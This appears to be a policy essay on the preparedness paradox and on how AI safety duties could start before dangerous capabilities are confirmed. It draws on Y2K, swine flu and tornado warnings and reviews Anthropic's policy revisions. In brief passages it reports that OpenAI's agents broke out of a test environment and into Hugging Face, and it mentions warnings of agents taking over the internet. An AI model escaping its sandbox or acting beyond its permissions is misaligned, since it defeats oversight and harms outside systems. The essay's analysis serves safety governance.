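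Companies also fail to organise work they would benefit from. OpenAI would have benefited from a reliable way to stop its own tests, but didn't have one when its models attacked Hugging Face. Karnofsky likewise thinks Anthropic needed its safety policy to get its classifiers built. He helped shape that policy, but his account fits the long list of routine security improvements the company still had to make in 2026.

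These examples show that self-interest is not enough to make companies adopt "no-regret" measures, but some measures may not deserve that label. A company that declines one may be shortsighted, or it may know of a drawback that outsiders have missed, such as taking engineers away from more urgent work. A planner should therefore find out why a company has not adopted a measure before concluding that it is no-regret.

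The sceptic is largely right about the worst threats, since ordinary maintenance will not keep out a major power's intelligence service. Some routine work still contributes to the stronger defences, because a secure facility also needs software inventories, vetted staff and good logs. Designs and small prototypes are also cheap enough to count as low-regret. The building is not, so a developer has to decide on it by comparing its cost with the probability and size of the loss it would prevent. A developer that waits until the building looks like a no-regret purchase will probably start too late.

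## When successful precautions look unnecessary

When a safeguard is ready in time and works, the harm it was meant to prevent doesn't occur. There would also have been no harm if the threat had been imaginary, so people who look back on a quiet year may decide that the safeguard was a waste. Successful precautions thus tend to make a threat look as if it had never been serious, which is known as the preparedness paradox. It is a particular problem for safeguards that are slow to build, because a developer has to pay for them for years and then justify the next one.

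A short calculation shows why the paradox is hard to avoid. Suppose people think a threat has a 50% chance of being real. Suppose also that a real threat would certainly do visible harm within a year unless the safeguard stopped it. The table shows how likely they should think it is, after a year without harm, that the threat was real.

| Chance that the safeguard stops a real threat | Probability that the threat was real, after a quiet year |
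|---|---|
| 0 percent (no safeguard) | 0 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 percent |
| 50 percent | 33 percent |
| 95 percent | 49 percent |

A year without incidents shows that a threat was imaginary if there was no safeguard against it, but shows almost nothing if there was a very good one. In that case, critics can't use the year to prove that the money spent on the safeguard was wasted, and the people who built it can't use the year to prove that they prevented a disaster.

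### The year 2000 problem

In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers wrote years with two digits to save scarce computer storage. In 2000 such a program might read 00 as 1900, and many people feared that banks, power stations and air traffic control would fail at the same time. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts US spending on the problem at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion. After January 1, 2000, people reported hundreds of faults, but none caused serious disruption.

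In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of this money was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the danger in 1999, thinks most organisations should simply have repaired faults as they appeared. One of his main examples is Italy, where the official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and repairs covered only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Yet Italy had no serious failures, and small firms and schools that had made no preparations had few or no problems.

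Italy did have some protection, however. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes estimates of each country's spending per telephone line, with the number of lines serving as a rough measure of how much technology the country used. The estimates were $195 for the United States, $97 for Italy and $38 for Venezuela. The real gap between the United States and Italy was probably wider, because these figures seem to cover only 1999 and the United States had started years earlier. The research firm behind these figures estimated total US spending at $134 billion, or about $780 per line.

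Late starters also had an easier job. In 1996, repairs cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of computer code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents. Suppliers had also corrected much of their software and equipment by then. Quiggin replies that if waiting was so cheap, Australia should have copied Italy. Waiting might have worked for Australia, but someone had to pay for the tools before late starters could use them.

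Tests are better evidence that the Y2K work was needed than the quiet New Year. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to January 1, 2000, they shut the reactor down because they did not recognise the date. When Chrysler did the same at a car plant, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. These faults were real, although Thomas, who reports both tests, ran Deloitte's international Y2K services and so has an interest in showing that the work was necessary.

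Other tests showed that part of the danger had been exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent. For a million chips, that means 10 failures instead of 20,000 to 30,000.

Y2K therefore shows the preparedness paradox in large systems that relied on dates, while for most other equipment it was a false alarm. Nobody knows how much of the money went to each. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who worked on Y2K preparations, told Slate in *Was Y2K a waste* that 80 to 90 percent of the spending was on target, but this was his own estimate. Neither the US nor the Australian government carried out a full evaluation afterwards. Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed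 their mind in the twenty-five years since.

Quiggin also points out that the same ambiguity can protect wasteful spending. An official who recommended repairing everything could take credit for a quiet New Year, while one who recommended waiting would have saved some money but risked the blame for any failure. A regulator writing AI rules may be in a similar position. The managers of an AI company have more reason to take too few precautions, because safeguards can delay their products.

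### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In February 1976, laboratories identified a new influenza virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Blood tests showed that it had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. Federal advisers recommended vaccinating the entire population.

According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), the government was in a hurry because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the normal supply for the next winter. If they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not resume production for several months. The health secretary received a memo with the argument that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness."

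The 1976 US swine flu programme cost $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, beginning in October. Unlike Y2K, the swine flu threat was plainly a false alarm. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine cannot be the reason, because the virus did not spread among the roughly four fifths of Americans who had not received it.

It also did harm. Some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 cases nationwide between October and January, 532 of them in people who had recently been vaccinated. Some of those people would have fallen ill anyway. The study estimated the extra risk for adults at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which would mean a little under 450 extra cases among 45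 million people.

According to an NEJM summary, the vaccine made the syndrome 4.0 to 7.8 times as likely in the six weeks after the injection, so it caused roughly 75 to 87 percent of the cases among vaccinated people in that period. Studies of later flu vaccines found either no extra risk or about one extra case per million.

The advisers had good reasons to prepare, so the false alarm alone does not show that they decided badly. But they settled two questions at once, whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it to people. One adviser wanted to stockpile it. Production had to start in the spring, but the injections could have waited for a sign that the virus was spreading. Stockpiling would have avoided every case of paralysis but still cost much of the money.

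The main objection to waiting, which Sencer and Millar describe, is that an epidemic might spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. At the 1976 pace, vaccinating all of the roughly 218 million Americans would have taken about 48 weeks. An AI developer is better placed to wait because it can switch on a finished classifier for all its users within days.

The programme's reputation suffered for several reasons. Newspapers reported its cost as $1.9 billion, which was the total for the spending bill that included the programme's $137 million. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, which suggested to the public that something was wrong with it. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting backlash against flu vaccination, but this is a historical judgement without an estimate of how many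 people later refused a vaccine because of the events of 1976.

### Whether people stop listening

The effects of false alarms on people can be studied more closely with tornado warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and can check each one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* discusses work by the economists Simmons and Sutter, who compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). They analysed deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 and adjusted for other factors that affect casualties.

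Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, roughly the typical difference between a place and the average, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. Simmons and Sutter found this effect whether they calculated the share over larger or smaller areas, and over longer or shorter periods.

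Other results fit less well. Earlier researchers had found little evidence that false alarms make people respond less to warnings. In a later survey, a county's actual false-alarm rate predicted how residents responded to warnings, but not how common they thought false alarms were. Residents also differed widely on what counts as a false alarm. If people ignore warnings because they have noticed that most are false, their impressions should follow the real rate. The extra deaths may therefore partly reflect some other difference between the places, such as housing or how well families plan.

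If forecasters issued fewer warnings to reduce false alarms, they would miss more tornadoes. An AI developer faces the same tradeoff when it sets the threshold for an early-warning alert.

AI warnings are also harder to judge afterwards than tornado warnings. A tornado warning doesn't stop the tornado, but an AI warning that leads to a safeguard may prevent the harm, and the public may then count it as a false alarm. Suppose developers issue 20 warnings, of which 10 are about real threats, and their safeguards stop 9 of those 10. The public sees 19 warnings followed by no harm, so the false-alarm rate appears to be 95 percent when it is really 50 percent.

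### From GPT-2 to the warnings of 2026

The best-known early dispute of this kind in AI concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam, fake news and abuse, so at first it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two other researchers had published a model of about the same size.

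Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of making it harder for academics to check its work. The phrase "too dangerous to release" became a joke, especially once much stronger models were freely available. Defenders answered that OpenAI had presented the delay as an experiment, and that waiting nine months did little harm and gave researchers time to study ways of detecting machine-written text.

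The critics have the better case on GPT-2. Releasing the full model ended the precaution, and no wave of harm followed. Nine months of research on detection is unlikely to explain that. The general worry was more accurate than its timing, since propagandists did go on to use OpenAI's later models.

Karnofsky fears a similar reaction if one company stops developing AI while the evidence of danger is still disputed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that a unilateral slowdown would probably "mostly be seen as crying wolf." METR's original 2023 proposal, which he helped develop, allowed a company to continue past its limits if less careful rivals were racing ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that it faced immediate catastrophic risks. He would now soften that language. He still thinks it might someday be best for a company to pause alone to "sound the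 alarm", depending on the evidence and the politics.

The tornado research gives his worry only limited support. Even if lost trust caused the whole effect, most of the trust remained, and those warnings came often. A company pause is rare and expensive, so people might take it more seriously than a routine alert, but they might also remember it longer if it seemed mistaken. Researchers have no comparable data on warnings about AI.

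Industry leaders split over Amodei's 2026 call for a slowdown, and some readers doubted that delaying pre-training was a real sacrifice for Anthropic.

Anthropic's decision in April to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview is a closer example of the paradox. By September the company had found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models. Supporters can credit the restrictions, while sceptics can argue that they were as unnecessary as those on GPT-2. But there is more evidence that Mythos Preview is dangerous. AISI has watched it complete simulated attacks on whole networks, and nobody had shown anything like that for GPT-2.

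### Telling an averted harm from an absent one

To find out whether a precaution worked, people need evidence that would look different if there had been no threat. This evidence can come from unprotected systems, records of blocked attempts, near misses and predictions written down beforehand.

#### Unprotected systems

Thomas quotes an unusually clear case from December 31, 1996, when control software at an aluminium plant failed because it could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. The failure shut down the plant and damaged its equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania used the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand, and the plant had no problems. The override would have looked unnecessary if the first plant had not failed.

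For AI, testers can make this comparison by running a model with its safeguards off. In a 2025 laboratory trial by Active Site that did this, novices with AI were no more likely to complete all the tasks than novices without it. This suggests that classifiers had little to do with the absence of biological attacks by novices in 2025, though the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

Outside the laboratory, Mythos Preview can be compared with the open-weight GLM-5.3, which is similarly skilled at building exploits but has weak safeguards. If criminals now use GLM-5.3 for many successful attacks, that would suggest the limits on Mythos Preview prevented similar attacks earlier. If they don't, the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic thought. But defenders fixed many flaws in the meantime, which protects people from every model, so a lack of attacks could also be due to those repairs.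 The comparison with Italy has the same weakness, because Italy benefited from repairs that others had paid for.

Records of harm to unprotected systems can also be incomplete. The Senate Special Committee found that 32 countries had reported no Y2K incidents to an international centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that people abroad "were simply embarrassed", according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Companies that lose data to an AI-assisted attack may be just as reluctant to report the loss.

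#### Blocked attempts

A misuse classifier leaves a record whenever it refuses a request, but we can learn little from the number of refusals alone. At the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, 100 million harmless queries would produce about 50,000 refusals. If people planning serious harm sent another 100 queries, and the classifier refused them all, those would make up only 0.2 percent of its refusals.

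Developers therefore have to study samples of the blocked requests and other activity on the same accounts. If someone asks for help with one step of building a weapon, repeatedly rephrases the request and then moves on to the next step, that is better evidence that the classifier prevented harm than many isolated refusals. Even then, the person might have failed without the classifier or found the answer elsewhere.

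Logs are less useful for weight security. They can show that someone tried to copy the weights and ran into a limit on outbound data, but an empty log could mean that nobody tried, that the defences discouraged attackers, or that a skilled thief left no trace. Hired attackers can help distinguish these explanations. If they get in without raising an alert, the empty log is not reassuring.

#### Near misses

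A near miss shows that a danger is real before it does its full damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which proved that agents can escape a test environment. The incident also showed which defences had failed. It is weaker evidence of how often such escapes would happen with better safeguards, or how much damage a more serious one would do.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss, because the system seems to have worked. In a similar case at a hospital in Sheffield, England, software that helped screen pregnant women for Down's syndrome had not been protected against the Y2K bug. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that the software miscalculated the mothers' ages from January 4 to May 24, 2000, so 150 women received wrong results. Four of them had babies with Down's syndrome, and two others decided late in pregnancy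 to have abortions.

Staff had noticed the odd results but thought they were seeing a different mix of women. The official report partly blamed overconfidence after years of good service. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they let a test continue after an alert.

#### Predictions made beforehand

A prediction is useful here only if the two sides expect different results. In 1999 most officials expected serious trouble in countries that had done little about Y2K, while Quiggin and other sceptics expected almost none. The sceptics were right, and they had evidence before the date. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. By the middle of 1999 no critical system was known to have failed, so the same ratio implied no critical failures in 2000. This argument was good for ordinary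 systems, but it could not rule out a fault that would appear only when the date changed.

An AI developer could publish similar predictions before activating a safeguard. It might estimate how many serious misuse attempts the safeguard will block in six months, how many hours expert testers will need to defeat it, and how much harm people will do with comparable models without it. If reviewers then found almost no serious attempts and little harm from the unprotected models, the developer would have a reason to relax the safeguard.

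Anyone who warns about a whole industry needs to predict what will happen both if people heed the warning and if they don't. Since Amodei warned in September 2026 that misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet within a year, several companies have delayed models or strengthened their defences. If nothing serious has happened by September 2027, his supporters can credit those measures and his critics can say there was never any danger. Both sides could reduce that ambiguity by stating now how many serious escapes they expect from companies that slowed down and from companies that did not.

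## Obligations that start before a capability is confirmed

A rule can require a developer to start work on a safeguard before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. There are at least five ways to design such a rule.

| Design | What starts the duty | What must exist, and by when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert level | A test result below the capability threshold | A response plan at once, the safeguard before a model reaches the threshold | A model jumps past the alert, or weak testing misses it |
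| Forecast | A prediction, made before training, that a model may cross the threshold | The safeguard, by the predicted date | The prediction is wrong, or the developer bends it |
| Dated public plan | Publication of the plan | Whatever the developer promised, by its own dates | The developer sets easy goals or moves the dates |
| Standing duty | Becoming a large developer | A basic set of safeguards, at all times | Some developers pay for protection they never need, and the basic set may not stop the worst attackers |
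| Activation period | Becoming a large developer | Proof that the developer can turn on a safeguard within, say, six months | The preparations exist only on paper |

### Alerts and the gap between tests

The best-known alert levels are those in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the 2025 versions, the company sets each alert level low enough that a model still below it should not reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the alert level, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and plans its response.

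Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. The company then decided that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not justify those safeguards. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more tests and faster preparation.

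The warning an alert gives depends on how often the developer tests. In the worked example with a 4.7-month doubling time, an alert at a quarter of the danger level comes 9.4 months before models reach that level. If the developer starts building at the alert, without waiting for confirmation, a six-month safeguard is ready 3.4 months early. But a model could reach the alert level the day after a test. The safeguard might then be ready only 0.4 months early with tests every three months, or 2.6 months late with tests every six months.

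In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve them. The change was reasonable, because frequent tests give no warning of an ability they fail to detect. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its earlier tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step.

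OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies more on the capability threshold itself. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability. The Critical rule also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level, so a forecast can trigger the requirement.

### Forecasts made before training

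A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier reached by any of its existing models. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. The estimate does not itself set a date for starting work on a safeguard.

A rule that set a deadline for starting work on a safeguard would have to specify which date in the capability forecast to use. Suppose a company sees a 10 percent chance that a capability arrives within 30 months and a 50 percent chance that it arrives within 48, and the safeguard needs a facility that takes 30 months to build. If the company starts building 18 months from now, there is a 50 percent chance that the facility will open too late. To reduce that chance to 10 percent, the company has to start today, even though its median forecast is four years away.

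Anthropic tried to build in a margin of this kind in its first policy, from 2023. Its tests had to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. How long the buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. At the baseline of ninefold growth a year used in version 3.4 of the policy, for example, it would last about ten months. That is enough time for a new classifier but far too little for a secure building. If progress doubled, which the policy equates with 81-fold growth a year, the buffer would last about five months.

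Anthropic removed the buffer in 2024 because it could not calculate the buffer with confidence. In one subject, its tests had not measured the buffer, and staff had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions." The company thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

### Standing duties and official deadlines

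A standing duty depends on who the developer is, so it can apply before anyone detects or predicts a dangerous capability. California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The framework has to cover capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased weights. But each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so it can limit its obligations by promising little.

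Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add two duties to what California and New York already require: regular reports on a developer's overall risk, and regular work with independent evaluators. Amodei's November 2026 proposals, described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), go further. They would require a company to assess the risks every time it began to train a frontier model or to use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release. The other three principles are embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on how fast the whole industry advances.

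The start of training is a sensible time to check weight security, but it is too late to start constructing a building to protect the weights. If the assessment found that the model needed one, the company would have to delay or go ahead without it. A law also has a lead time. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.

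Voluntary deadlines can come sooner. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, encourages companies to bring in evaluators as Anthropic has done. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due. Under these deadlines, the companies must have people and procedures in place whatever their models can do, but there is no date for any particular safeguard.

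The nearest thing to an activation period is the SL5 Task Force's goal that a developer be able to turn on its strongest security within six months. Such a rule would make a late alert much less harmful. In the worked example, again without waiting for confirmation, a developer that needs only six months could start when models reach a horizon of 16.5 hours, while one that still had to build the whole facility would have needed to start at a horizon of 29 minutes.

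### From required safeguards to public goals

Anthropic's policy has contained most of these designs at one time or another.

| Date | Change to the policy |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | First version: each level of capability requires a level of safeguards, and Anthropic will pause if they are not ready |
| October 2024 | One threshold becomes a checkpoint; the sixfold buffer disappears |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for the next level before its models get there |
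| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Version 3 drops the pause and adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports |
| April and May 2026 | Three smaller revisions, one of which lets the trust that helps oversee Anthropic request outside reviews |
| July 2026 | Version 3.4 redefines the threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic made the May 2025 revision in the same month it activated its ASL-3 protections. The company argued that the danger depended on many people having access to an unprotected model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but a company that writes its own requirements can relax one shortly before it has to meet it, and outsiders then have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

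Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4, but does not promise to reach that level alone. Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI writing in a personal capacity, point out that the old policy started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match them, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

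Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in some cases, depending on its competitors. These are models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has protected it well, it will delay its own if necessary to match those protections. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. The first may seldom hold, because US companies are only a few months apart.

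The threshold for automated research has become harder to cross. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed it if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4, unless AI has replaced the research staff, overall progress has to double, automation has to be a plausible main cause, and the trend has to point to further acceleration. A large speed-up from AI does not count if other factors slow progress by the same amount. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement and admits that the threshold has been hard to define. Even crossing it would not oblige the company to have SL4 security.

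Both versions suggest that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, which would be an alert level. As of December 2, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current and had not added an alert level to the policy.

### Karnofsky's case for achievable goals

Karnofsky objected to the old policy mainly because Anthropic could not meet its next targets within the two years in which the capabilities might arrive, and because those targets distorted risk assessment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he adds that the targets also stopped motivating people. The company had worked urgently towards ASL-3, but the goals for the next level seemed "daunting and abstract." He and others had based them on what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could meet them. He thinks a public goal works best if it is ambitious but achievable,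 just as he runs five kilometres faster when he is trying to beat his own record than when he is trying to beat the world record.

He also doubts that the threat of a pause made the old policy effective. In his experience, it worked because everyone at Anthropic knew leadership had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. Embarrassment and poor performance reviews could have much the same effect. He has found lawmakers far more willing to require what companies already do.

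Setting only goals that a company can reach soon suits classifiers better than secure buildings. A facility that nobody can finish in two years may be possible in four, but only if someone starts now. A company that sets only short-term goals may find in 2028 that it still cannot finish the facility within two years.

### The Roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic set its first Frontier Safety Roadmap goals on February 19, 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old versions, so readers can compare each goal with the result.

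| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two chosen and begun by April 2 |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
| First phase of a study of work under extreme security | May 15, then September 30, 2026 | Finished by the second date, with little on physical security |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete by July 8 |
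| Checks that training follows Claude's Constitution, a public document on how the model should behave | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, then retired on October 19 |
| A better internal search for jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |

This is a fairly good record, and the jailbreak goal was a difficult research problem that Anthropic was only moderately confident it could solve. The alignment goal is the most doubtful case. Anthropic had tested its arguments for the models' good behaviour less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely sampling its training data for conflicts with the Constitution, because the samples showed nothing that existing reviews had missed. It retired the goal without a replacement while it considers which alignment goals are useful.

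Under the policy, Anthropic commits to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic did that here, because Anthropic chose the goal, judged the result and decided to retire the goal.

The company's other follow-up has been mixed. After the report on customers' data, it decided a new dated goal would not help, because other internal processes would keep the work moving. It replaced the policy goal, but more than three months later. It now plans to publish a proposal on embedded evaluators by December 15 and a framework for controlling the pace of AI by January 15, 2027.

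Anthropic set every target in the table at most eleven months ahead. A dated plan could still cover a facility that takes 30 months to complete if it included dates for steps such as choosing a site, ordering chips and starting construction. A missed date for choosing the site would then reveal the delay years before the facility was due to open.

### Whether goals without penalties bind anyone

The simplest criticism of the Roadmap is that nothing happens if Anthropic misses a goal. The policy describes the goals as "not hard commitments." Williams and Freund think the loss of the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking the old promise would have caused a public outcry, but that a report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and defends the release will attract less attention. They describe Anthropic as "grading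 its own homework" and worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects more broadly to self-regulation. Amodei compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks. Karpf answers that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that a company missed a goal can publish the finding but can't make the company finish the work.

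Yet the old commitment may have bound Anthropic less than many people thought. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They conclude that it is better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would break, or to use the exception and then argue that its own models added little risk. Their view of version 3 improved as they studied it, partly because the Roadmap contains concrete steps where the old policy had only undefined standards.

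They also suggest commitments that would bind Anthropic without threatening its business. Anthropic could guarantee minimum staffing or a minimum budget for its Roadmap goals, or require the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. A guaranteed budget would be particularly useful for safeguards that take a long time to build, because outsiders could check the spending each year, long before the safeguards were due.

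Anthropic's decision to postpone pre-training until January shows that a company can delay for a few weeks without a binding promise. In the policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where its written commitments do not require it. But Stanton quotes Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

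A law or the courts could supply the missing penalty. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI rule. If a developer misses its published date for a safeguard and then suffers the attack the safeguard was meant to prevent, that date might be quoted in court. This gives companies a reason to meet their dates, but also to publish fewer of them.

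### Which duty suits which safeguard

The lead time largely decides which design can work.

| Safeguard | Suitable duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secure building, special chips | Forecast, with dated steps | The lead time is longer than an alert's warning |
| Vetted staff, response team, basic security | Standing duty | Useful whichever capability appears |
| General software for building classifiers | Standing duty for companies with large public services | Also useful against fraud and other everyday misuse |
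| Classifier rules for a new subject | Alert | A few months' work, and hard to specify earlier |
| Moving a model into a finished secure site | Activation period, started by an alert | The slow work is already done |

These duties depend on each other. An activation period is useless unless an earlier rule got the facility built, and an alert for a new classifier leaves enough time only if the general software already exists. A lawmaker who wants to regulate as little as possible could start with the standing duties and require a published forecast for the slow projects. The forecast costs little and would show everyone when the expensive decisions are due.

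Even a forecast may not justify making every company build its own large, expensive facility. Companies could instead be required to have guaranteed access to a shared site by a certain date.

### Forecast errors, evasion and small developers

According to Karnofsky, a rigid commitment makes the wrong action harder later if the people who write it foresee the future correctly, but makes the right action harder if they don't. A December 2024 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment therefore urges policymakers to encourage companies to develop their risk management quickly and keep revising it, instead of choosing between detailed rules and waiting. It also suggests that critics look at how often a company revises its framework and whether the company resolves the open questions it has listed.

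This is good advice for tests and classifiers, which a company can change in weeks. A building is harder to revise, so a forecast-based duty should let the developer stop at fixed points, for example between design and construction. At each point the developer would publish a new forecast next to the old one. If the new forecast put the expected date two years later, the developer could postpone the next payment. Forecasts from outsiders would help show whether the company's own dates were unusually late.

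Developers can evade each design in a different way. They can test a model half-heartedly to avoid an alert, predict a late arrival to escape a forecast-based duty, or fill a public plan with work they have nearly finished. A rule is harder to evade if several events can start the same duty, such as a test result, the size of a training run, a rival's release or a fixed date, whichever comes first. Evaluators inside the company could check how thoroughly it tested, and an unannounced drill would show whether the company can activate a safeguard within six months.

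How tempted developers are to evade a trigger also depends on how much the trigger requires of them, as Karnofsky found under Anthropic's old policy. If an alert only requires a developer to spend $5 million on designs, hardly anyone has a reason to distort the test result. Rule-makers can therefore get more honest test results by requiring cheap preparation early and expensive measures later.

It is hard to decide which small developers to exempt. Anthropic's policy recommends trying to spare them unnecessary paperwork and allows one risk analysis to cover a group of similar models. SB 53 sets the line at $500 million in revenue, and frontier developers below it still have to publish basic information about their new models. Revenue is easy to check but is a weak indicator of how dangerous a developer's models are.

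A safer rule would reduce the paperwork for small companies but still base the safeguards on what their models can do. A start-up far behind the frontier could meet the forecasting duty with one page showing that its next model will be weaker than others already in public use. A start-up that expects to reach a threshold would have the same duties as a large company, with shared facilities or public money to help it meet them. Because a small company may become subject to these duties very quickly, the rule should cover the model it is planning as well as the ones it already sells.
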